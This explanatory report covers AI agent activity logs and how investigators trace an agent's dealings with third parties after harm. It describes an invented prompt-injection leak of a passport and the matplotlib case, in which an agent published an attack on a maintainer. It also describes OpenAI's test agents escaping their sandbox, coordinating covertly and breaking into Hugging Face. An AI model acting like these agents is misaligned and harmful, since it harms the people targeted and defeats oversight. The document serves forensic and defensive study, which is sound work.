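# Activity logs for AI agents: tracing interactions with third parties and online services after harm

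## What an agent's activity log is and who holds one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a payment service. Its activity log is a stored, time-ordered record of its inputs, outputs and actions. Such logs matter most after harm has occurred, because they may be the only way to find out that the agent dealt with a third party, meaning a person, organisation or other agent besides the user and whoever runs the agent. For example, an agent that lost its user's money or leaked a company's files may have dealt beforehand with a third party that neither the user nor the victim knows exists.

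### How an agent acts

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, explains that the model writes a structured request and the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry it out. A request of this kind to something outside the model is called a tool call. The scaffold, which some engineers call the harness, is the software around the model that assembles its input, carries out its tool calls and returns the results.

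Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, works. The scaffold first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the computer it is running on and the user's message. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to print a file's contents. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. That reply goes to the user and ends the turn. According to Bolin, a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents, which the first agent starts to handle part of the task.

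The user writes only one of the agent's inputs. The rest come from the scaffold and tool results. For example, a user might ask an agent to arrange a trip to a conference. The agent searches for hotels, opens four hotel pages from the results, signs in to a booking site with the user's account, pays, and emails the hotel about a late arrival. The user named the conference but none of the hotels. One of the four pages might also contain a prompt injection, which is text placed there to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. The agent's next tool call could then go to an address that the page's author chose.

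Even the set of tools can change during a run. Codex accepts tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and Bolin notes that those servers can alter the tools they offer mid-conversation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 deployed agents, found that 20 support the protocol. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) argue that because agents combine tools, sub-agents and data sources as they run, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. Investigators therefore need a record of the run to find out what an agent contacted, since its documentation can show only what it was able to contact.

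### The 2024 proposal and its widening

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed activity logs, alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, as a way to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, and considered two kinds of holder. The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent and offers it to users or uses it itself. The service provider is the operator of a website, programming interface or platform that the agent uses. The logs are meant to help investigators trace a harm to its source and link an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user.

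The proposal leaves open how much a log should record. A deployer might keep only summaries, or only actions above a threshold of significance, while a regulator might require a full record from an agent in a high-risk setting. Chan and colleagues present these as options and do not call for immediate adoption, because fuller logs cost more to keep and analyse and reveal more about the people who use agents.

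*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an activity log that records all of an agent's inputs and outputs separately for each component. The components include every model in the system and all parts of the scaffold, such as filters and parsing code. For a model, the log includes the prompts, any outside material such as web pages, the actions, and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. The paper recommends that developers and deployers store all this by default, with timestamps and identifiers for the session and the component.

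Splitting the log by component can help investigators find where a failure occurred. In one of their examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffold did not pass on all the error messages. An investigator with only the model's replies would conclude that the model had overlooked the error, but the scaffold's log would show that the model never received it. The wider definition also seems better for tracing third parties, because a log confined to significant actions would include the payment for the hotel but could easily omit the page view that delivered a prompt injection.

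People in the field use the term "log" more loosely than either definition. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), for example, counts as a log any record generated when someone uses an AI system, including the scores from earlier tests.

### Records that resemble an activity log

Real-time monitoring means analysing an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can stop it. It need not store anything, so a deployer can monitor every action and still have no record to give an investigator a month later. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping a chat log.

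An agent identifier is a label, sometimes cryptographically signed, that a service can use to identify which agent or deployer a request comes from. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, and a website can check the signature against a published key. It was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to sign its requests. The signature applies to a single request and does not record what the agent did before or after it.

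People write incident reports after the event and choose what goes in. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues point out that they omitted the information needed to establish how and why the agent complied. To establish that, an investigator would want the log, with the email as the agent took it in, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. Incident reports also have no agreed purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, mention documentation, reproducing the incident, assessing liability and supplying forensic evidence, which call for different amounts of detail.

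A debugging trace is closer to an activity log, and can serve as one if somebody keeps it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, gives the example of LangSmith, a tracing tool. The developer wraps chosen functions in a few lines of extra code. Only the wrapped functions produce their own entries, each nested under the function that called it. Developers also tend to need these traces and logs only briefly. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) found that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours but keeps its conversation transcripts.

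The log also includes the agent's own account of what it did, such as the message "I added the architecture.md you asked for" at the end of a Codex turn. This message is recorded alongside the tool calls it is supposed to describe, and it may not match them. For most users, the message is the most visible part of the run. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as final and leaves the tool calls in a file on disk.

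### Where the records arise

No single organisation necessarily has the whole story of a run. Records can arise in at least six places.

| Place | What its records can contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and its replies, including requested tool calls | Proof that the customer's software carried out a call; a reliable link between requests from one run |
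| Scaffold or deployer | Instructions, tool calls, results and permission checks for the whole run | What a service did internally with a request; the inner workings of other parties' agents |
| User's device | Local transcripts, commands, file changes and scheduled tasks | The model's full reasoning; events on remote servers |
| Network gateway | Destination and time of traffic that crosses it, and the content if the gateway can decrypt it | The reason for a request; traffic that starts on someone else's servers |
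| Service provider | Requests to that service, the account behind them and the service's response | The user's instruction; the agent's dealings elsewhere; often, any sign that the sender was an agent |
| Other agents | Messages they exchanged with the first agent and what they did next | The first agent's instructions and earlier steps |

An entry in a model provider's log is good evidence that the model requested a contact, but weaker evidence that the contact happened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which customers build their own agents. The researchers could analyse each call in its context, but they could not reliably join separate requests into sessions or determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. In Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, they could follow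 a session from start to finish because Anthropic supplies the scaffold as well as the model.

When the provider runs the tool, a gateway at the customer's office would not capture the request to the website. According to Anthropic's documentation, the customer's application executes some tools, but web search and web page retrieval run on Anthropic's infrastructure and the customer receives the result. Some customers also have agreements under which the provider stores no data. Codex resends the conversation with each request partly so that OpenAI can support these agreements.

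A deployer is usually best placed to keep an agent's activity log. Chan and colleagues observe that it generally has access to all of the agent's outputs, and in principle to the inputs, though it may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what the software could log, including incoming messages, tool calls, memory updates, use of credentials and network requests. Users' access to such records varies more. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 10 of the 30 agents gave detailed traces of their actions, and six gave summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the enterprise products, the public documentation did not make clear whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

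Some agents have no deployer in this sense, because people download and run them on their own hardware. The user's device may then hold the fullest record. To learn what such a device retains, Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies. They found transcripts that recorded each tool call with its arguments and a unique number, and each result under the same number. Separate files recorded scheduled tasks that the agent had run without a preceding request from the user. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model provider returns, which was a summary for leading models such as Claude and Gemini. It does not permanently store the exact input that the model received.

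Users also know things that transcripts don't contain. Ezell and colleagues note that if an agent works in a browser and its log consists of screenshots, the log may not show that the user agreed to a website's data collection in an earlier session.

Wang and colleagues distinguish logging code built into the agent's software from interception at a boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Interception does not require changes inside the agent, so an organisation can use it with a closed product, or with one it does not trust to log its own behaviour. However, interception captures the request without the reasoning that led to it.

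Only service providers hold a service-side record, which is their own account of the requests they received and what they did with them. They may not know that an agent was involved. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index published stable identifying names and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as the Chrome browser on an ordinary home or local connection. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that about one site in five refused an agent that declared itself as AI, and that most of the refusals disappeared once the same agent claimed to be a browser. Deployers therefore have a reason not to label their agents honestly, and a website cannot verify the declared name anyway. An investigator may therefore have to match the service's entries to the deployer's using a value that appears in both, such as a request number or account name.

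When an agent works with other agents, each may have its own log. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's sub-agents keep separate transcripts, in which the parent agent's instructions can appear under the label "user". Someone who read only a sub-agent's transcript could blame a person for an instruction that the parent agent wrote. If one of the agents belongs to another company, so does its log, and the investigator has to ask that company for it.

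### Four questions about a log

Suppose that a week after the conference trip, someone uses the traveller's card details for fraud, and an investigator suspects one of the hotel pages. The investigator first needs to find out whether the agent opened that page before the fraud. A log entry with the page's address and the time of the visit would help a lot in answering that.

The record then needs checking for gaps and later edits. If the deployer logged payments but not page views, a missing entry is very weak evidence that the agent didn't visit a page. Existing entries may also be unreliable if someone could have edited the file afterwards.

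Causation is harder to prove. The agent may well have visited the page but sent the card details only to the genuine booking site, and the fraudster may have bought the number from an unrelated data breach. Even a complete, unaltered log of the visit would not rule this out unless it also recorded what the page contained and what the agent sent afterwards.

Finally, even a technically perfect log leaves open the legal questions of whether the company that holds it may keep it, whether the company must hand it over and whether a court will rely on it. The log may contain the traveller's emails and account details, and the company may be in another country.

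## Tracing an interaction from the harm back to a third party

To find out whether an agent dealt with a third party, an investigator can start from either end of the interaction. Working outward, the investigator reads the agent's log, lists the services it contacted and asks each one for its own record. Working inward, the investigator starts from something the victim or a service holds, such as an odd request or a published post, and identifies the agent behind it, then its deployer and its user. Both directions depend on finding matching values in two parties' records, which let the investigator pair their entries.

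### An invented example

The following case is invented. On Monday an employee of a travel firm asks the firm's agent to move a client's hotel booking. The agent changes the booking, reads a page of hotel reviews, and sends a scan of the client's passport to a form on a site the firm has never dealt with. On Thursday someone uses the scan to apply for a loan in the client's name. The form's owner built it on a commercial form-hosting service that keeps records of uploads.

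The table pairs the agent's log with the services' records. The agent's entries show when it sent each request and when the reply arrived, by the scaffold's clock. Each service recorded times by its own clock.

| Entry | Agent's log | Service-side record | Values in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 to 10:14:04. Booking service: change reservation. Reply: confirmed, HX482 | 10:14:03. Changed reservation for the firm's account, HX482 | Account name, confirmation number |
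| 2 | 10:15:20 to 10:15:21. Review site: fetch page. The reply tells guests to upload a passport and gives the form's address | 10:15:18. Sent page to the firm's network address | Network address, page address |
| 3 | 10:15:47. Firm's document store: open passport scan, 412,806 bytes | 10:15:47. Agent's account opened the scan | Account name, file name |
| 4 | 10:16:05 to 10:16:06. Form host: fetch form | 10:16:17. Sent form to the firm's network address | Network address, form number |
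| 5 | 10:16:31 to 10:16:33. Form host: upload scan, 412,806 bytes. Reply: received, K-5521 | 10:16:43. Stored upload of 412,806 bytes, K-5521 | Receipt number, file size |
| 6 | 10:17:10 to 10:17:11. Mail service: tell client the hotel has changed | 10:17:10. Accepted message | Message number |
| None | No entry | 10:16:33. Form host stored upload of 398,112 bytes from another network address, K-5520 | None |

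The email in entry 6 did not mention the form, so neither the client nor the employee had any reason to suspect it. The firm's investigator finds it by working outward:

1. Set the time window. It ends with the loan application on Thursday and starts when the agent first had access to the scan.
2. Find every run in that window that could have touched the scan, searching by client, file name and file contents. Include scheduled runs and sub-agents, since the employee may not know about them.
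3. List every outside address in those runs and find out who operates it. The form host is only a supplier to the form's owner, so the investigator also has to ask it for that customer's name.
4. For each contact, work out what the agent received and what it sent.
5. Ask each operator for its records, supplying the matching values and a window a few minutes wider than the log suggests. Then pair the entries and look into any that remain unpaired.

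An unpaired entry in the service's records may come from another customer, as K-5520 does, or from a request the agent made that is missing from the agent's log.

### Pairing entries when the clocks disagree

Going by the recorded times alone, K-5520 looks like the agent's upload, because the form host stored it two seconds after the agent started sending and stored K-5521 twelve seconds after. Here the receipt number identifies the right upload, but many services don't issue one, and then the investigator has to estimate the difference between the agent's clock and the service's.

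Suppose the agent sent a request at time *s* and received the reply at time *r*, both by its own clock, and the service stamped the request with time *T* by its clock. The service must have stamped it between those two moments, so its clock was ahead of the agent's by at least *T − r* and at most *T − s*. For entry 4, the difference is 11 to 12 seconds. The agent's upload should then appear in the host's record between 10:16:42 and 10:16:45, which fits K-5521 and rules out K-5520. Timestamps in whole seconds add an error of up to about a second, which is too small to matter here.

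By the same calculation, the review site's clock was two to three seconds behind the agent's. Without this correction, the site would seem to have sent the page before the agent requested it. The estimate works because the two requests to the form host were only 26 seconds apart. A comparison from the week before would be less reliable, since clocks drift and computers correct them.

Entry 2 remains the weakest pairing in the table because the two records share no request number and everyone in the travel firm's office uses the same network address. An employee could have opened the same review page at about the same time.

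### Working back from the service's record

Now suppose the firm suspects nothing, and the police come across the form while investigating other frauds. They start from upload K-5521. The form host's record gives them a network address, and the internet provider can tell them it belongs to the travel firm. The firm's gateway log may identify the machine that made the connection. The police then search the agent's log for K-5521 and find the run, with the employee's instruction at the start.

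Each step needs a record from a different holder, and the trace stops at the first missing record. If the agent had run on rented cloud servers, for example, the address would have led to the cloud company, which would have had to identify the customer using the address on Monday morning.

The client has less information. She can list the people and companies she gave her passport to, but the form's owner isn't on that list. The lender may be able to help if it kept the image from the loan application. If that file is byte-for-byte identical to the travel firm's scan, the search narrows to whoever held a copy of the scan, though this wouldn't prove that the thief got it through the form.

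### What an entry can prove

A tool call without a result proves only that the agent attempted contact. The address might not have existed, or a firewall might have blocked the request. A reply from the service, or an entry in the service's own logs, is evidence that it received the request.

Proving that the agent read the reply takes more evidence. The scaffold may have truncated a long page before passing it to the model, or dropped it after an error. The best evidence is the model's input, but some software, such as OpenClaw, doesn't keep it. Without that record, the agent's later actions can help. In the invented case, the form's address appears in the review page and nowhere earlier in the run. The agent used it 44 seconds after receiving the page, so the model almost certainly had that part of the text. Searching a log for the first appearance of a value is a simple way to find which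 input supplied it.

To show that the agent handed over data, the investigator needs the content of the outgoing request or at least its fingerprint. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The log entry "form submitted" would not show whether the agent sent a passport or a dietary preference. The host's record of 412,806 stored bytes supports the agent's entry, but a matching fingerprint would be much stronger evidence than a matching size.

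A completed action is a change on the service's side, such as the new hotel reservation. The reply with confirmation number HX482 is good evidence of that change, but services sometimes accept a request and reject it later, so the investigator should check the reservation itself.

Investigators need different records depending on whether the agent was reading or writing. A page the agent reads can change what it does next, so the investigator needs a copy of the page as the agent saw it, because the site may have changed it since. When an agent writes, the risk is in the data it sends, so the investigator needs that data and its destination. A single request can involve both. For example, an agent that fetches a web page can leak a client's passport number by including it in the page's address, and a log that keeps only the site's name would not show the leak. Investigators should therefore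 check the full address before treating a page fetch as harmless reading.

### Numbers, accounts and network addresses

Request numbers are the best ordinary values for matching records, provided both sides store the same one. The number a scaffold gives a tool call usually stays inside the scaffold, so numbers that the service issues and returns, such as K-5521, are more useful because they end up in both records without any prior agreement.

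An account name connects a request to the account holder, but an agent often signs in as its user, which leaves no trace of the agent in the service's record. A credential such as an access key can identify the agent or run if the deployer issues a separate one for each. Logs should contain a fingerprint of the credential rather than the credential itself, since anyone who obtained the log could use a working key.

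Some companies now give each agent its own account. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives a managed agent a directory identity with named owners and sign-in logs. The same identity appears in Microsoft's security and administration tools, so staff can follow an agent across them. In the invented case, this identity would help the travel firm find the employee responsible for the agent. The form host, as an outsider, could not search the firm's directory.

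Websites most often have network addresses and browser names. The names are easy to fake, and the addresses can mislead too. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the confusion on cloud platforms, where an agent's operator publishes as its own an address that it rents from the platform. When a model provider fetches a page on the agent's behalf, the website records the provider's address, which the provider's other customers share.

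### Trace headers

Large online services already have a way of following a request through many programs. W3C's *Trace Context* (2020), a web standard, defines headers that travel with a request and identify it. The main one is called traceparent. According to HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the documentation of a software library that implements the standard, it contains a version number, a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits, a parent ID of 16 digits, and two digits of flags. The trace ID stays the same for the whole chain of requests. The parent ID changes at each step, so an investigator can work out which program called which.

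If the travel firm's agent sent this header and the booking service stored it, the investigator could pair their log entries by trace ID without comparing clocks. Trace IDs are long enough that two randomly chosen ones will practically never be the same.

The header works less well between unrelated organizations. A service may ignore it, and many companies replace incoming trace IDs at the edge of their network for security. According to Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, Dapr, a tool that connects the parts of an application, creates a new trace ID whenever a request arrives without one. So if one program fails to pass the header on, the chain splits into two with no shared trace ID. A sender can also put any value in the header, so it doesn't prove where a request came from.

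Trace Context became a W3C recommendation in February 2020, and W3C published a revised edition in November 2021. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) still listed the next version, Level 2, as a planned deliverable. The charter also excludes browsers' handling of Trace Context headers from the group's work, so an agent that operates an ordinary browser can't rely on the browser to send them. The agent's developer would have to add them.

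### Tokens that name both user and agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing their password. The software receives an access token and sends it with each request. An ordinary token may identify only the user, in which case the service cannot tell the user's own requests from the agent's.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as a proposed standard in January 2020, offers a remedy. The agent sends an authorisation server one token representing the user and another representing the agent. The server returns a new token that names the user as the subject and, in a field called "act", the agent as the current actor. If the booking service stores both names, its record shows that the agent changed the reservation on the employee's behalf.

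The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so a company's records may not mention the agent even if it uses token exchange. Token exchange also wouldn't have helped with the passport form, which accepted uploads from anyone without a token.

### Signed web requests

A website can check an agent's signature even if it has no prior relationship with the agent. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard published in 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request with a private key. Meunier and Major's draft, from the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, applies the standard to agents and other automated visitors.

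The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a secure web address. Each signed request carries that address, the signature, a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, and the times when the signature was created and expires. The website fetches the keys and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the website can store the address as an agent identifier. The identifier stays the same when the operator changes keys, so the website can recognise the agent over months.

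The signature proves that someone who held one of those keys signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They also advise against keys that belong to individuals, for privacy reasons. A signature will therefore usually lead to a company at best, and the investigator will need that company's log to find the user.

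How much the signature proves about a particular upload depends on which parts of the request it covers. The draft requires it to cover only the name of the website and the address of the keys. Anyone who sees a request signed this way can attach its signature to a different request to the same website, for another page or with other contents, until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. If the travel firm's agent had signed only the required parts, the form host could not use the signature to prove that the agent sent the passport. To provide that proof, the agent would also have to sign the type of request, the page it was for and a fingerprint of the uploaded data. The draft makes these three optional. Most automated requests only fetch pages, and a compulsory fingerprint would force agents to hold data in memory that they would otherwise send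 as they went along.

Operators are supposed to replace their keys and remove the old ones, so the key needed to verify a request may be gone by the time anyone investigates. A website that wants to rely on signatures later should store the signed parts of the request, the key and the result of its check. That result can be "verified", "invalid" or "unverified", and "unverified" may only mean that the operator's key server was down. The absence of a signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent sent the request.

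The draft became a working-group document on 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. It is intended to become an IETF standard but is still a work in progress. The IETF's companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web Bot Auth* (2026), describes a card on which an operator can publish an agent's identity, purpose and keys, similar to the "agent card" that Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024. In their example, a regulator receives reports of a financial scam, matches the identifier in the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

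### How sub-agents break the chain

Suppose the travel agent had told a sub-agent to "complete any pre-arrival formalities", and the sub-agent had uploaded the passport using a browser on another company's server. The form host would have recorded only the browser company's network address. To trace the upload back to the employee, the investigator would need the browser company's record and both agents' logs, with a matching value at each handover.

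The chain is easiest to lose when the first agent's log contains only the sub-agent's final answer, such as "formalities complete". Chan and colleagues noted that there was no general method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent, so the log entry for its launch may be the only sign that it existed. If both agents use the same account, the service's record cannot show which of them acted. A user may also start a new agent with the old one's memory and instructions, and the investigator may then have to read the two logs as one.

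A deployer can preserve the chain of delegation by giving each sub-agent its own number and storing it with the number of the agent that launched it. A trace ID can preserve the chain across several programs if all of them pass it on. Token exchange can record the delegation in the token itself. The token for the upload would name the employee as the subject and the sub-agent as the current actor, with the first agent nested inside as the previous actor. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request considers only the subject and the current actor. The nested names are informational, but they are still valuable to an investigator.

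Signatures preserve less information. Suppose an agent works through a remote browser. The agent signs its request, and the browser adds a second signature that also covers the first. A website can check both to establish that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. It can't establish that the agent authorised the browser to act, because Meunier and Major's draft, which gives this example, doesn't cover delegation. Another proposal may fill part of this gap. In February, Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether to adopt a new header for distributing keys. One of the header's four methods uses signed tokens for delegation.

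### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent published a written attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Shambaugh (2026) documented the search for the person responsible in four blog posts, under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh worked inward from the harm, with only public records to go on.

Those records show quite well what happened. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in pull request 31132. Shambaugh closed it because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the change. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice. The account name, the pull request and the link connect the rejected code to the post, which anyone could read. The crustacean emoji on the account's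 profile pointed to OpenClaw, which has a lobster theme.

A reader then showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. Shambaugh found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody was directing it, because a private message from the operator would not have appeared on GitHub. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day when the account was active, but much of its activity was replies to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake.

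None of this revealed the operator's name. An account name identifies a person only if another record links the two, and the public had no such record. Shambaugh explained that people can run OpenClaw on their own machines without registering. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account. The agent's statements didn't help either. In one comment, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

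News coverage added false evidence when Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI system had invented. Ars Technica later withdrew the article, but anyone who had relied on it would have had a worse record of events than the GitHub thread.

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they wished, and to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys created after the event can prove that someone controls an account now, but not who they are or what they did the week before.

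The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported, and described the project as a social experiment. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Chan and colleagues had warned in 2024 of a similar risk, that a malicious user could combine systems from different deployers to avoid detection.

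The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent. The estimate rests on indirect signs, such as the speed of the writing and a difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond GitHub and acknowledged that the operator's account could be invented. OpenClaw's transcripts would have been far more useful, since they normally include the user's messages. The operator published the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality, but that file doesn't record what anyone told the agent on the night of the attack.

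Other records may well have led to the operator's name. GitHub probably had the network addresses used to sign in to the account, and the model providers probably had payment details. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account so that a public record would survive, but that record would not include sign-in addresses or the operator's messages.

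## What logs revealed in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders could not read the matplotlib agent's transcripts, so they could not check its operator's story. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had reached external systems they had no permission to use. Both companies had transcripts of their incidents.

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated to find out whose agents had broken into its systems. Anthropic already knew which agents it had run and needed to determine whether they had harmed anyone.

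### What Hugging Face found on its own

By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had worked out that autonomous agents had carried out the intrusion, and it had a list of the credentials they had touched. It did not know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone can download.

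Hugging Face got much of its evidence from a third party's code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. A customer of the cloud company Modal had set up the sandbox, and the agents had worked from it. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox while it was shutting them out. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face matched these actions to its own platform logs, including those of its programming interface and of the machines that process datasets.

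Hugging Face had records from both ends of the interaction but could not identify the agents' deployer. The sandbox belonged to an uninvolved Modal customer. The agents had also used credentials that ordinary Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so the service-side records showed those users' account names.

The origin of the agents' requests may have been a more direct clue. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the agents' transcripts. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned some of the agents away as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so its addresses would probably not have looked unusual in the logs.

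Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

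### How the two investigations met

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how it discovered that the agents were its own:

1. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data.
2. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal research systems. Staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Nothing yet suggested a connection to Hugging Face.
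3. On 20 July they examined files that the agents had stored in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them.
4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion.
5. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server, from which the agents were supposed to install software.

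OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI recognized its involvement when Hugging Face replied that the credentials had already been revoked.

Together, the three matches made coincidence unlikely, though the credentials were the weakest evidence. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. A credential taken from inside Hugging Face's systems would be much better evidence. OpenAI writes only that the credential match made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname was stronger evidence because it led to OpenAI's infrastructure. Others could also have used the account at Organization 1, since its credential had leaked publicly, but two unrelated intruders are unlikely to have used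 it to store files from the same victim in the same week.

### What would have shortened the search

The match came four days after the disclosure and a week after the last action that Hugging Face reconstructed. This timing was partly luck, because the alert on 19 July came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI, that activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. Without it, the match might have taken much longer.

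The message of 17 July was a missed opportunity. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, and apparently neither company considered that OpenAI might be the source. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by then, sending it to OpenAI could have answered that question the same day. A company attacked by unknown agents could send the main AI developers a list of hostnames, account names and fingerprints of stolen credentials, and ask them to search their records.

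OpenAI could also have searched its own transcripts without help. Hugging Face had described many short-lived sandboxes and what looked like software for security research, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym the week before. These agents weren't supposed to have internet access, so any reply from an outside website should have stood out, even though many harmless transcripts would mention Hugging Face, a common source of data.

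Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs well before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to another alert found ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board, and the person on call advised that the run did not need to stop. When the server failed in early July, the leaders handling the failure did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. If the earlier findings had reached those leaders, someone reading Hugging Face's disclosure would have had good reason to suspect OpenAI's agents.

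### What METR and Redwood Research could settle

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

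The reviewers had two main records: about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning traces, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one.

The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, did badly on this test. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

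OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board where the agents left their messages. This added most of the missing transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the reviewers traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a probable author. They concluded that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of that activity, because many had gaps or ended early. Searching for the channel the agents had used worked much better than searching for signs of wrongdoing, but it depends on knowing the channel, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

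From the larger set, the reviewers could tell with some confidence that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They could also tell that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The reviewers could follow how one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others because they could see which agents had written and read each message.

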